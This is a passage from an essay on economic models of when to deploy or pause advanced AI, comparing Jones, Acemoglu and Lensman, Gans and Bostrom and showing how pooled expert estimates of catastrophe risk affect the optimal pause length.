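In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI stops running. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an online extension of the paper, allows the economy to grow by 2% a year without AI. This makes AI less attractive, and in one case it cuts the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15.

The extension then considers a six-month pause for safety research before deployment. AI would bring 30% growth and a hazard of 1% a year, which the pause lowers to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause does more harm than good because it postpones the growth. It helps only when γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. Gains reach 3.27% of the value of the future, while typical losses are around 0.4%.

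In the version of the model where society chooses how long to pause, the hazard falls by a fixed percentage with each year of the pause. At 10% a year, a five-year pause lowers it from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. In the original results, a pause was worthwhile only if the hazard fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. A correction in August 2025 reported that the code had found local instead of global optima, and that pauses are worthwhile in some further cases. The corrected code is therefore a better basis than the original table for arguing for or against a pause.

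Jones's one-off gamble can show how the pace of safety research interacts with the pooled probability. Take γ = 2 and 10% growth from AI, and suppose that consumption grows by 2% a year during a pause while the risk falls steadily. A pause is worthwhile if the initial risk is above these thresholds:

| Rate at which the risk falls, per year | AI raises consumption only | AI also doubles life expectancy |
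|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 3.0% |

If AI only raises consumption, the best choice under the panel's arithmetic mean is to pause for almost seven years when the risk falls by 10% a year, and for just over six years when it falls by 20%. At 5%, immediate deployment is narrowly better. Under the median and the log-odds average, immediate deployment is better in every row. If AI would also double life expectancy, immediate deployment is better under the arithmetic mean too.

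If the experts agree on how fast the risk would fall, expected welfare for a pause of any given length is linear in the initial risk, so the arithmetic mean of their initial estimates is the right input when those estimates are treated as rival hypotheses. If they also disagree about how fast the risk would fall, the analyst should average the risk that each expert expects to remain at each date.

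### Regulating while learning

Governments can also let some industries use a technology before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, where society learns about the risk of misuse over time. In their model, the best policy is gradual adoption that usually starts slowly and speeds up. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption.

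The model's input is society's current belief that the technology is dangerous, written as μ(t) in the *Online Appendix*, rather than a survey estimate of catastrophe. This belief helps set a damage threshold, and sectors whose potential damage is below the threshold can adopt the technology. Because μ(t) is in the denominator of one term, a lower belief raises the threshold, so more sectors can adopt.

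The choice of average can affect how long a regulator delays adoption. Suppose a dangerous technology would reveal its danger at a rate of 10% a year. Each year in which nothing goes wrong then lowers society's odds that it is dangerous by about 10%. A regulator who starts from the panel's arithmetic mean of 2.78% needs almost 22 safe years to reach 0.32%, where a regulator using the log-odds average would start. Neither may see any reason to wait in a sector where damage would be small, but the first could delay adoption two decades longer in a sector where it would be large.

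Learning about harms can also favour faster adoption. Gans (2024), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms only by watching people use AI, faster adoption reveals those harms sooner. The argument is stronger when society can reverse the adoption. Gans also cites a study of medical implants in which patenting fell by 35% once it seemed that liability law might be extended, which suggests that uncertainty about regulation itself discourages innovation. Learning through use is a good reason to try out AI where mistakes are small and reversible, but it doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would survive to use what was learned.

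### The case for moving faster

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) argues against long delays. It compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ageing and ordinary disease, which superintelligence might cure. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

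The paper's simplest model counts only expected years of life. In that model, launching superintelligence is better than never launching it at any risk up to about 97%. For a person with 40 years left, that threshold assumes a successful launch would add about 1,300 years. All the survey averages mentioned so far are below 97%, so the choice of pooling method doesn't change the result of that comparison. The more elaborate models add safety progress, discounting and the declining value of extra years. In those models, the best policy is usually to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

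The pooled probability matters more for the length of that pause. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying in any year and would live for a very long time if superintelligence succeeded. Waiting exposes them to ordinary death but gives researchers time to lower the risk. If m is the annual death rate, k the rate at which the risk falls and p the risk today, a short delay improves the person's chances when:

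p > m / (m + k)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, delay is justified only when the initial risk is above 9.1%. The panel's averages are all lower, so none supports a delay. The 2023 survey's mean of 16.2% does support one, though its median of 5% doesn't. For the panel's arithmetic mean to justify waiting, the risk would have to fall by at least 35% a year. A fall that fast may be more plausible once researchers have the finished system to study, which would favour pausing just before deployment rather than years earlier.

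The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. Delay is very bad for present people because many of them will die while they wait. A few years' delay matters little to people who might live thousands of years from now, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom's introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk for later work. Bostrom also told a critic in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that the interests of existing people are one component of a fuller view, perhaps one group in a moral parliament. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

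An older essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. It also concludes that if a developer will deploy as soon as the risk falls below its own high threshold, better safety techniques may only lead to earlier deployment without reducing total risk.
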